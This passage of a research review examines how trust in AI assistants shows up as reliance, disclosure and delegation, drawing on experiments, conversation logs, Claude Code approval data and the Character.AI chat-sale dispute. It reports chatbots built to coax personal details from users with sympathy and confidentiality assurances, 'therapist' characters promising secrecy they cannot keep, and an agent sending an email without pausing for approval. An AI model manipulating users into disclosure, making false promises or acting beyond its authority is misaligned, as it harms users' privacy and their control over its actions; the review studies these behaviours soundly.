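An agreement rate would have given a quite different impression, because the doctor and the AI ended up both right or both wrong in 67% of cases (3,611 of 5,352). But in 94% of those cases they had also started that way, so the AI accounts for little of the agreement.

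By the same counts, doctors gave way to wrong advice in 14.4% of disagreements, more often than to right advice. This may be partly because Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong. A doctor who began with the right answer could be marked wrong just for becoming unsure. Measured by weight of advice, which has no such cut-off, the doctors moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

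Trust explained 5.8% of the variance in weight of advice. Küper and colleagues report much larger figures for the other two measures, 24.1% for RAIR and 21% for RSR, but these appear to be correlations that they mistook for shares of variance. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance is *F*/(*F* + residual degrees of freedom), where *F* is the test statistic. Their results give:

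- RAIR: 13.9/(13.9 + 222), or about 5.9%
- RSR: 10.2/(10.2 + 222), or about 4.4%

The square roots of these shares are 0.24 and 0.21, which match the printed figures. Trust therefore only weakly predicted all three measures. It was also related to RAIR and RSR in opposite directions. Doctors who reported more trust accepted more good advice and more bad advice, but showed no sign of better judgment about when to follow the AI.

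An experiment with a very different task gave almost the same result. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office. They had to predict from grades, family background and other data whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each student's outcome and got 11 of the 15 right. Of the 298 people who finished, 152 saw the AI's prediction immediately, and 146 had to give their own answer first.

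Trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it explained about 6% of the variance in each, close to the figure for the dermatologists. Agreement was high, at 73%, but people who disagreed with the AI at first changed their minds only 35% of the time. Spillner and colleagues point out that someone whose hunches usually match the AI's will have a high agreement rate even without trusting it.

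The experiment also showed that the two-step procedure can change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure. People who had to give a first answer accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw the AI's prediction straight away. Spillner and colleagues had expected the opposite, because Buçinca and colleagues had found that giving a first answer made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Users of an ordinary assistant rarely write down their own answer before they ask, so a switch rate measured in the laboratory may not apply to them.

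These correlations probably understate the connection between trust and reliance, because each participant had few chances to rely on the AI. Among the dermatologists, RSR was calculated from an average of only 2.6 cases per doctor, so each doctor's score depends heavily on chance. The trust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9. If the reliability of the RSR scores was as low as 0.5, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation from 0.21 to 0.21/√(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.31. Trust would still account for only about a tenth of the variance in RSR.

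Reliance can also stay the same while trust varies. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Reliance can differ from trust partly because people deciding whether to follow advice compare it with their own judgment. Suppose a patient thinks an assistant has a 60% chance of being right about a rash and her own guess has a 30% chance. She should follow the assistant, even though she thinks it could easily be wrong. A dermatologist who gives the same assistant an 80% chance and her own diagnosis a 90% chance should overrule it, even though she trusts the assistant more than the patient does.

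Evidence from both experiments fits this account. The dermatologists who were more confident in their first rating gave less weight to the AI's advice. More experienced doctors trusted the AI less and were less willing to follow it. In the student support experiment, people who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it as much as everyone else, perhaps because they doubted their own judgment even more than they doubted the AI.

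Reliance depends on effort as well as self-confidence, since accepting an answer saves work. Scharowski and colleagues list workload and the risks of the task among the other influences on reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* cites research in which people relied on AI they did not really trust, particularly when they were short of time or the decision was hard.

People sometimes turn to an assistant because the alternative is unavailable or unpleasant. One of the students in that study, who trusted teachers more but turned to AI more often, did not want to bother the teaching assistants. Another knew that AI makes mistakes but could consult it without anyone judging, and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". The study involved only eight computer science graduate students and measured reliance partly through their stated preferences. Much of what they described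 is also closer to use than to reliance, because choosing whom to ask comes before deciding whether to accept the answer. Still, a student with nobody else to ask has only their own judgment for evaluating the AI's answer.

The questionnaires add to the gap. One of the four statements that Schemmer and colleagues used was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." That statement suits an assistant that handles someone's money or secrets, but it has little to do with whether a hotel review is fake. Researchers also ask for one overall rating at the end of an experiment, whereas participants decide whether to follow each piece of advice separately. A questionnaire about a narrower judgment, such as how often the AI would be right when the participant was wrong, might predict reliance better.

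### Checking in real conversations

People in experiments know a researcher is interested in how they treat the advice, and most have little to lose. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked instead at conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly or agreed to have collected. They identified 368,644 user replies to answers containing a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked. A language model sorted these replies into three groups. *Checking* means the user asks for support, for example "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" *Challenging* means the user disputes the answer or offers a correction. *Accepting* means the user does neither and carries on.

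Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of replies, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the most sceptical tenth had a rate of about 71% or more. These sceptical conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%). A plausible reason is that users can see faulty code fail, whereas clumsy writing is rarely wrong outright.

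Users challenged an answer 24.6 percentage points more often when they had just challenged the previous one than when they had accepted it. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, a gap of 18.3 points remained. About three quarters of the gap therefore arises because some conversations contain many challenges, whatever their order, so an average across all users would describe few of them well.

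Even a user who wants to check an answer may have little to check it against. Nearly a third of the answers (31.9%) referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because an audit suggested that about a third of these detections were false, but the gap would still be large. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" is not an independent check, because the same system answers.

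Users did not necessarily rely on the assistant in the other 71.3% of cases. A user who called a pharmacist before replying would count as accepting if the reply did not mention the call. The labels are also uncertain. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many instances the model had missed.

The largest gap in the data comes from the method, which classifies each answer by the user's next message. The last answer in a conversation has no next message, so it can't be classified, yet it may well be the one the user acts on. For example, a patient who reads that her two drugs are safe together might close the window and take both pills without replying.

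## Disclosure, or telling the assistant about oneself

A conversation log rarely shows whether a user acted on an answer, but it contains everything the user told the assistant. Users disclose information about other people as well as themselves, so disclosure can expose someone who never chose to take the risk. For example, a father who asks an assistant about his daughter's eating disorder exposes her more than himself.

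### Measures of disclosure

The simplest measure of disclosure is a count of personal details. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search conversations for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. One researcher also labelled 60 of the conversations by hand. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. An older tool, Microsoft Presidio, scored only 0.32, so counts made with such tools deserve little confidence.

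A count treats a hobby and a psychiatric diagnosis as one item each. It therefore needs two companions: *sensitivity*, which is how much damage the information could do, and *identifiability*, which is how easily a stranger could tell whose it is. The three factors in this product show why both matter:

expected harm = chance that the record reaches someone who would misuse it × chance that they can tell whose it is × damage if they can

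The patient could lose a job over her old addiction, but only if someone can connect it to her. Disclosing her name alone would easily identify her but do little harm.

In a survey of more than 1,100 people, *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* found that respondents were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them. But leaving out their names may not keep them anonymous. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, Smalley (2026) reports a warning from Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, that months of detailed chats can identify someone even without a name.

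Many studies measure only trust intentions, by asking people how likely they would be to reveal something. Conversation logs record behaviour, and early studies of them found plenty of disclosure. Zhan and colleagues describe one analysis that found medical records and payslips in shared ChatGPT conversations, and another that found users discussing their health and relationships. But logs cannot show whether what users disclose is true, and people do lie to chatbots.

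Users also give away information without choosing to. An operator can store a user's IP address, and a model can infer facts the user never stated. Zhan and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred people's location, income, age and sex. Such information should not count as trusting behaviour, because the user did not decide to disclose it. It still adds to the user's risk, so someone who discloses very little may be more exposed than a count of their disclosures suggests.

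### Chatbots designed to collect personal information

Zhan and colleagues ran a randomised trial to see how much a chatbot could get people to reveal. They built twelve chatbots by combining three language models with four sets of instructions, and assigned each of 502 participants to one. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot, and could choose any topic. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

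The *benign* chatbots were not instructed to collect anything. The *direct* ones asked openly for personal information at every turn. The *user-benefit* ones answered the user's request first and then asked. The *reciprocal* ones also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot and reported whether they had given it false information. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of these reports against the recruitment company's records and confirmed 40 cases of faking. The table's last column shows how those cases were split among the four types.

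| Chatbot | Personal information collected | Trust compared with benign | Confirmed cases of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least | n/a | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | No significant difference | 4 |
| User-benefit | More than reciprocal | Lower | 17 |
| Direct | More than reciprocal | Lower | 16 |

The chatbots that collected the most information were also the least trusted. Participants rated their trust after the conversation, so intrusive questions probably lowered the ratings. Even so, participants told the direct chatbots more because they were asked, without needing to trust them more. In about 85% of their conversations, the benign chatbots rarely requested personal information, and most of their users volunteered almost nothing.

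Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective because its users felt less at risk and reported less faking, although it collected fewer details than the other two. It is unclear whether the strategy collected more true details, because nobody counted true and false details separately. The figures for faking may also make the benign chatbots look better than they were, since users who revealed nothing had no details to fake.

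People disclosed far more in conversation than on a form. When Zhan and colleagues offered people a more personalised chat in return for filling in a voluntary form, 24% disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three types of prying chatbot. Only 6% answered every question on the form, while more than 80% responded to every request from the chatbots. People may find it easier to leave part of a form blank than to ignore a question in a friendly conversation.

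People mostly revealed mild details such as their age, hobbies and country. They revealed health conditions and income less often. The trial is therefore better evidence of how chatbots can build up a profile than of how they might extract a secret. The largest of the three models collected the most information, and its users trusted it no less. All three models are weak by current standards, so the trial may understate what a similar chatbot could collect now.

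### Weighing benefits against risks

According to the *privacy calculus*, people disclose when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. The patient mentions her addiction because a safer answer is worth more to her than the small chance of a leak. *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which customers were more willing to give personal information in return for customised offers.

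The trial tested this idea. Zhan and colleagues predicted that the user-benefit chatbots would collect the most information because they gave something before they asked, but these chatbots collected no more than the direct ones. However, the two groups differed less than the researchers intended. In 54.1% of their conversations, the direct chatbots also met the user's request before asking for information, although they weren't instructed to.

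A more serious objection is that users can seldom estimate the risk. The benefit of a better answer arrives in seconds, but the harm depends on who will hold the record in five years, which the user cannot know. Rosenberger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kehr and others in which reminders about the risks of sharing sensitive data made people focus less on the benefits. People who had already weighed both sides should not need the reminder. One can also use the calculus to explain almost any choice after the fact, by assuming that the person valued the benefit enough.

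If people do weigh risks, explaining how a system handles their data might change what they share. Rosenberger and colleagues tested this with a fictional sleep app, SleepOptima, that promised tailored advice. The 240 participants read that their data would go to a human expert, to a transparent AI that used traceable if-then rules, or to an opaque neural network. They rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to share 14 kinds of information, some of it about their sex lives.

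People rated the transparent AI at 5.19 for transparency and the opaque one at 3.92, so the descriptions worked. Yet average willingness to disclose was 5.85 for the human expert, 5.82 for the transparent AI and 6.02 for the opaque AI, and the differences were not significant. These averages were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for transparency to raise them. People may also have had no strong reason to hold back from an app that did not exist.

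Trust in AI did predict willingness to share. In the transparent group, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more willingness, compared with 0.20 in the opaque group and close to zero among people who imagined a human expert. The near-zero result makes it unlikely that the link arose only because some participants ticked high numbers for everything.

The link looks stronger when the AI is transparent, but Rosenberger and colleagues did not test the two AI groups against each other. The slopes differ by 0.25, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of roughly 0.14 for that difference, so it falls a little short of conventional significance. They also measured trust only after people had read a description of the system, which may have influenced the ratings.

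Among people offered the same sleep app, those with more trust in AI say they would share more. This is compatible with the trial, which compared different chatbots and found that the least trusted ones collected the most information, because a chatbot that keeps asking can collect more while lowering its users' trust. An evaluator who compared two assistants by how much their users disclose could therefore mistake an assistant's persistence for its users' trust.

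### Stated concern and actual conduct

Surveys have long found that people who say they worry about their privacy hand over their data anyway. Researchers call this gap the *privacy paradox*. Norberg, Horne and Horne did much to popularise the idea in 2007 by comparing what people said they would disclose with what they did disclose. On a strong reading of the paradox, privacy questionnaires would be nearly useless for predicting behaviour.

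In the sleep-app experiment, general concern about privacy did not significantly predict willingness to share in any group. This supports the paradox less than it seems to, because participants only reported how willing they would be to share with a fictional app, and the experiment did not observe any actual sharing. Rosenberger and colleagues also list several earlier studies in which privacy concerns did make people less willing to disclose.

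Part of the paradox may come from comparing a general worry with a particular decision. Someone can object strongly to companies collecting personal data and still see no harm in telling a sleep app when they go to bed. The same mismatch weakened the link between trust and reliance when researchers compared one overall rating of trust with many separate decisions about whether to follow advice.

In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, people who thought a chatbot asked for too much still gave it information, but they were also the most likely to give it false or incomplete information. One introduced himself as "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)", and others named a continent instead of a country or an age range instead of an age. The researchers interpret their results as a case of the paradox. These answers suggest another explanation, which is that a simple count of disclosures includes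 answers from people who were acting on their concern.

Of the 61 people whose claims Zhan and colleagues could check, 57 had told the truth about whether they had faked their details. Many had given the chatbot false details about facts that the recruitment company already held and the researchers could look up, which suggests that they saw the chatbot as a separate recipient with less right to know.

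### The norms of the setting

That last reaction fits the theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that each social setting has norms about how information should flow, and that a flow violates privacy when it breaks those norms. She does not equate privacy with secrecy or total control over information. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

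A patient who tells her doctor about an addiction follows the norms of a medical consultation. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the fact is no more secret or sensitive than before, but the recipient and the terms have changed, since she spoke in confidence. *Contextual integrity* thus explains how someone can disclose freely and still have a legitimate complaint about what happens next, whereas the idea of a privacy paradox implies that such a person is inconsistent.

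Several participants in the trial reacted this way. One asked for advice about changing jobs and was asked for their name and age. They had expected questions about their skills, which would have made sense to them. On average, people rated the questions from the direct and user-benefit chatbots as less relevant and less justified than those from the reciprocal chatbots. The reciprocal chatbots asked roughly as many questions, so the number can't explain the difference, but they tied each question to what the user had just said.

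The theory has limits as an explanation of behaviour. Nissenbaum mainly aimed to say when a flow of information is appropriate, and people may break the norms by disclosing something, or keep quiet when the norms would let them speak. The norms for AI assistants are also unsettled. An assistant can answer as a doctor, a friend and a search engine in one conversation, and people expect different things of each. A user who assumes that the norms of a doctor's surgery apply may be badly mistaken, because a chatbot that plays a therapist does not take on a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

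### Telling a machine because it does not judge

A patient who is ashamed of her addiction might never tell her doctor about it, but she might tell an AI assistant because it cannot think less of her.

The best-known evidence for this motive comes from Lucas and colleagues (2014) at the University of Southern California. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* reports that they recruited 239 adults for a simulated clinic interview with a virtual human, an animated character on a screen. Some believed a computer controlled the character, and others believed a person did. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people who thought they were talking only to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and answered more openly. Lucas and colleagues attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

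In a companion paper, *It's Only a Computer*, the same team (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues) had either software or hidden human operators run the character, and independently varied which of the two participants believed was running it. People who believed the character was automated reported less resistance to disclosure and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a human actually operated it affected only how usable participants found the system.

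In both studies, every participant talked to a virtual human. The studies compared having no human audience with having a hidden one. *Pacific Standard Features ICT Findings Showing People Disclose More* (2014), a summary by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, goes further and states that people disclose more to a virtual human than to a health professional. But a patient may dislike having an unseen stranger listen in through a virtual human and still be willing to confide in a doctor she knows.

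Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, compared a chatbot with a doctor and got the opposite result. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but the questioner was a doctor in the room, a doctor typing through a computer or a chatbot called MindGuideBot.

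Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor at a computer and 3.85 for the chatbot. Willingness was 0.59 standard deviations lower with the chatbot than with the doctor in the room. The chatbot did not make people feel less inhibited than either doctor did. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that in a serious medical matter, doubts about an AI's accountability outweigh any relief at not being judged.

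Participants in their experiment only imagined the consultation, so nobody actually disclosed anything. Many people in the typing-doctor group also suspected they were dealing with a machine. Their average agreement with a statement to that effect was 5.12 out of 7, not far below the 5.92 in the chatbot group. Willingness to disclose did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the study gives little evidence on whether people object to AI or to communicating through a screen.

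Other findings are also mixed. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites research in which employees preferred AI counsellors to human ones for talking about stress. *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* tested a service for HIV and mental health support in South Africa. One user was glad not to "worry about people judging me for seeking help", but another was less comfortable because the automated replies did not seem to relate to her.

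*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an earlier experiment in which people told a social robot more and more over ten conversations in five weeks. The robot's inability to judge them didn't change during that time, so the increase must have had another cause, perhaps growing familiarity or the affect-based trust that made people confide in colleagues. In another study by the same team, people shared more with a human than with a robot.

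Freedom from judgment probably matters most when shame is the main obstacle to disclosure and the person doesn't need the listener to do much. It matters less when someone wants treatment, because they then want a listener who can help and be held accountable for mistakes. In both cases, a person can want to avoid judgment without thinking the machine is competent. A man might tell a chatbot about his drinking precisely because he doesn't take it seriously as a doctor. He would score high on disclosure and low on reliance, and averaging the two scores would wrongly suggest that he has moderate trust in the chatbot.

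### The assistant and the company behind it

A language model may form no opinion of a man who tells it about his drinking, but the company that runs the model may keep what he wrote. Millions of people had reason to consider this when Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters for weeks or months, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell its assets. Those assets included users' conversations, since the company stores every exchange on its servers, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes.

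Some of the characters had promised confidentiality. According to Smalley, a court filing by the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, quotes a chatbot telling a user, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that told consumer groups testing it that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

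A model can generate such a sentence but cannot keep the promise, because it has no control over the servers or a sale. The company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business changed owners. According to the Trustee's filing, the company had updated that policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The policy also contained the statement "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", so even a careful reader could have been reassured.

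In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) puts the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, including over 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Users had talked to "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The archive linked each chat to a profile and an internet address. For users the company had flagged, it also linked the chats to a risk score, which the company had produced and users had not disclosed.

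The attorneys general objected that the terms left the buyer free to ignore the old privacy policy, refuse users' requests to delete their chats and sell the data again. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the privacy promises would end when the deal closed. Saubestre thought that the old policy would bind a buyer, who could change it with users' consent, but she said this in October, before these terms existed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

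On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its platform. The bidder had raised its offer from $10 million to more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not move. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

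Contextual integrity helps clarify this dispute. The company argues that the purpose stays the same because users will go on talking to the same characters. The attorneys general point to a new recipient and to the November terms, which put no limit on further use. Each side can be right about the part it describes. Excluding minors meets one of the objections. The buyer also says it is committed to high privacy standards, but that statement is weaker than a duty a court can enforce.

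Once users' words were on the servers, this risk depended on the company's finances, its contracts and the bankruptcy court, not on the model's answers. The words went into the same archive whether a character gave excellent or terrible advice about an eating disorder. A warm manner or a false promise may have led people to confide more.

Even an accurate judgment of the company would have given users only limited protection. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November 2026, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Someone who confided in a "therapist" character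 a year earlier could not have judged whether the eventual owner of the conversation deserved their trust, because that owner did not yet exist.

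## Delegation, or letting the assistant act

The users of Character.AI put themselves at risk through what they typed. An assistant with access to a user's bank card and inbox can also harm them by acting on their behalf.

Delegation comes in grades, which differ in how late the user can still stop a mistake.

| Grade | What a patient's assistant does | What remains for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Names a pharmacy that stocks the drug | Place the order |
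| Draft to approve | Fills in the order form | Read, correct and submit it |
| Action with confirmation | Prepares the order and asks whether to pay | Say yes or no |
| Action reported afterwards | Orders and pays, then tells her | Cancel if there is still time |
| Standing authority | Reorders whenever she runs low | Withdraw the authority |

A suggestion delegates nothing, since the patient still does everything herself, and following it is simply reliance.

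These grades measure how much authority the AI has, which is different from how much work it does. *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) grades delegation by how much of an AI's output a comic author accepts, from all to none. But an author who accepts a whole storyline can still decide whether to publish it. Authority is also separate from ability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, so even a very capable agent might only write drafts.

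The personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in September 2026 mix several grades of delegation in one errand. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes its agent, called a "dot", noticing that a television the user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. It needs standing authority to watch prices and confirmation to request the refund. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need approval. For other tasks, users choose what the dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

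Meta's agent, Muse, can order groceries or call customer service for a user (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). Muse makes its own plan and carries it out once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, helps to prevent online actions that the user has not approved (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). If one approval covers many steps, the user delegates more by authorising a plan than by authorising a purchase.

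### The case for a third dimension

Someone who follows advice still makes the last decision, and someone who delegates may not. This changes the likely cost of an error even if the assistant is equally accurate in both cases:

expected loss = chance of a wrong action × chance that nobody stops it in time × damage that nobody can undo

Suppose an assistant gets 2% of orders wrong, each wrong order wastes £100, and a patient who places the orders herself notices half of the errors. The errors then cost her an average of £1 an order if she follows the assistant's suggestions and £2 if she lets it order alone.

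Delegation may also harm people other than the user. Bad advice usually affects them only if the user acts on it, whereas an agent can send a colleague a confidential file before the user knows about it. Delegation should therefore depend on whether an action can be undone, whom it affects and whether the agent follows its instructions.

This argument shows that delegation is often riskier than reliance, but not that it involves another kind of trust. Under Mayer and colleagues' rule, a person with a single level of trust will take advice but refuse to delegate whenever that trust exceeds the risk of reliance but not the risk of delegation. Stronger evidence would be a reversal like the one Gill and colleagues found between reliance and disclosure. For example, people might let a dull but obedient program pay their bills while ignoring its medical opinions, and take medical advice from a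 brilliant but unpredictable program while refusing to let it pay their bills.

Gillespie's inventory, by contrast, counts delegating a task as one way of relying on someone's skills. Automation researchers also use "reliance" both for acting on a system's information and for letting the system act. In their usage, a pilot relies on an instrument for a reading and on an autopilot to fly the plane.

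*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) defines delegation as accepting an AI's output instead of acting independently. It contrasts this with *consultation*, in which a person takes ideas from the AI but keeps control of the final decision. On this view, a person who lets the AI's choice stand has delegated, even if they carry out that choice themselves.

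### Three hard cases

When a programmer accepts a page of AI-written code without reading it, Biswas and colleagues count this as delegation, with some justification. The programmer had the final say but didn't use it, so any fault enters the file just as if the AI had put it there. However, the code does nothing until it runs. A programmer who tests it first can still catch the fault, but there may be no such chance if an agent runs the code as soon as it is written.

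The second case is a user who glances at a drafted email and presses send. She would probably notice a wrong recipient but miss a wrong date, so she relies on the assistant for the date even though she sends the email herself. If she does this with every draft, her emails will contain nearly the same mistakes as if she let the assistant send them all.

Suppose an agent finds a flight, fills in the passenger's details and asks before paying. The user has delegated the search and the form but kept the decision to pay. She relies on the agent's summary to make that decision. If the summary leaves out that the ticket is non-refundable, she may approve the purchase without knowing it.

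Reliance and delegation overlap when a user approves an agent's work, because the approval protects the user only if they check the work first. The two are easier to separate in other cases. A patient who takes two pills together because an assistant said it was safe is relying on the assistant without delegating anything to it. If the patient instead checks the combination with a pharmacist and then has the assistant order the pills, they are delegating the order without relying on the assistant's medical advice.

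### How carefully people approve

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in an agent's work improves the results and people's judgment of those results. In the study, 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and paying a $12,000 credit card debt from savings. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Only some participants could edit the plan. Independently of this, some had to check each action and approve, correct or replace it, while for others the agent acted automatically.

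He and colleagues counted trust as *calibrated* when a person trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. Involvement helped people repair faulty plans and actions but did not make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse.

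The study has two weaknesses. All three high-risk tasks had faulty plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones, so the effects of risk and plan quality are hard to separate. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and a current agent would make fewer and probably subtler mistakes. Still, the findings suggest approving an action requires much the same skill as judging advice.

Field data come mainly from Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's Claude model writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, but the approval rate alone is not enough to show this. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests.

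A better test came from 1,053 paid testers who did not know which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. By the formula above, stopping 13.6% of dangerous commands leaves 86.4% of the expected loss, if all the commands would do equal damage.

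These testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, because it was replacing most approvals with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline over a session is hard to attribute to the artificial setting alone, since the setting was just as artificial at the start.

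Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They look harder at plans, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. The gap suggests that people who approve single actions with little scrutiny can still have firm views about what the agent should do.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. A language model read each transcript and attributed every meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

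### Acting without approval

Many users skip approvals altogether. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This may be partly because people who dislike the tool stop using it before reaching 750 sessions.

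Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that follow one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Counting approvals would therefore lead a researcher to conclude that trust rises with experience, although counting interruptions might lead to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's proposed explanation is that experienced users no longer check every action in advance and instead step in when something needs correcting. The reasons for interrupting fit this explanation. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

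Defaults make such figures harder to interpret. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users usually had to choose to let it act freely. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Someone who has never opened the settings may therefore now delegate more than a cautious user did in July, without having greater trust in the agent. Similarly, chatbots that keep asking questions can raise counts of disclosure without users trusting them more.

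Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to undo. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while a sender can't take back an email once it has reached someone else. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about half of them in software engineering, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

### Sending an email and recommending an internship

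If delegation is a third dimension of trust, people should treat an irreversible action differently from advice, even when both come from the same agent. *Assistant or Actor?* reports a study in which 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks in about half an hour. After each task, they rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how well it went, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

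| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out on every measure. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused for a review. The study introduces the term *delegation regret* for dissatisfaction with an action the agent performed well enough but the user would not have authorised.

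High stakes alone do not explain the result, because the students were relaxed about the assignment check, where an error could cost them a grade. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student. The email also had the lowest success rating, which may explain some of the lost trust. The low rating is less likely to explain why students wanted the agent to ask first, since they rarely wanted this for the schedule, which had the next lowest rating.

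The study included only one action that reached another person, so it cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from that of embarrassment in front of a professor. The drop in trust could also have occurred because the action was riskier, even if participants had only one general level of trust in the assistant. Delegation regret is better evidence for a separate dimension of trust because it concerns whether the agent stayed within its authority, which more accurate advice would not address.

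### What predicts delegation

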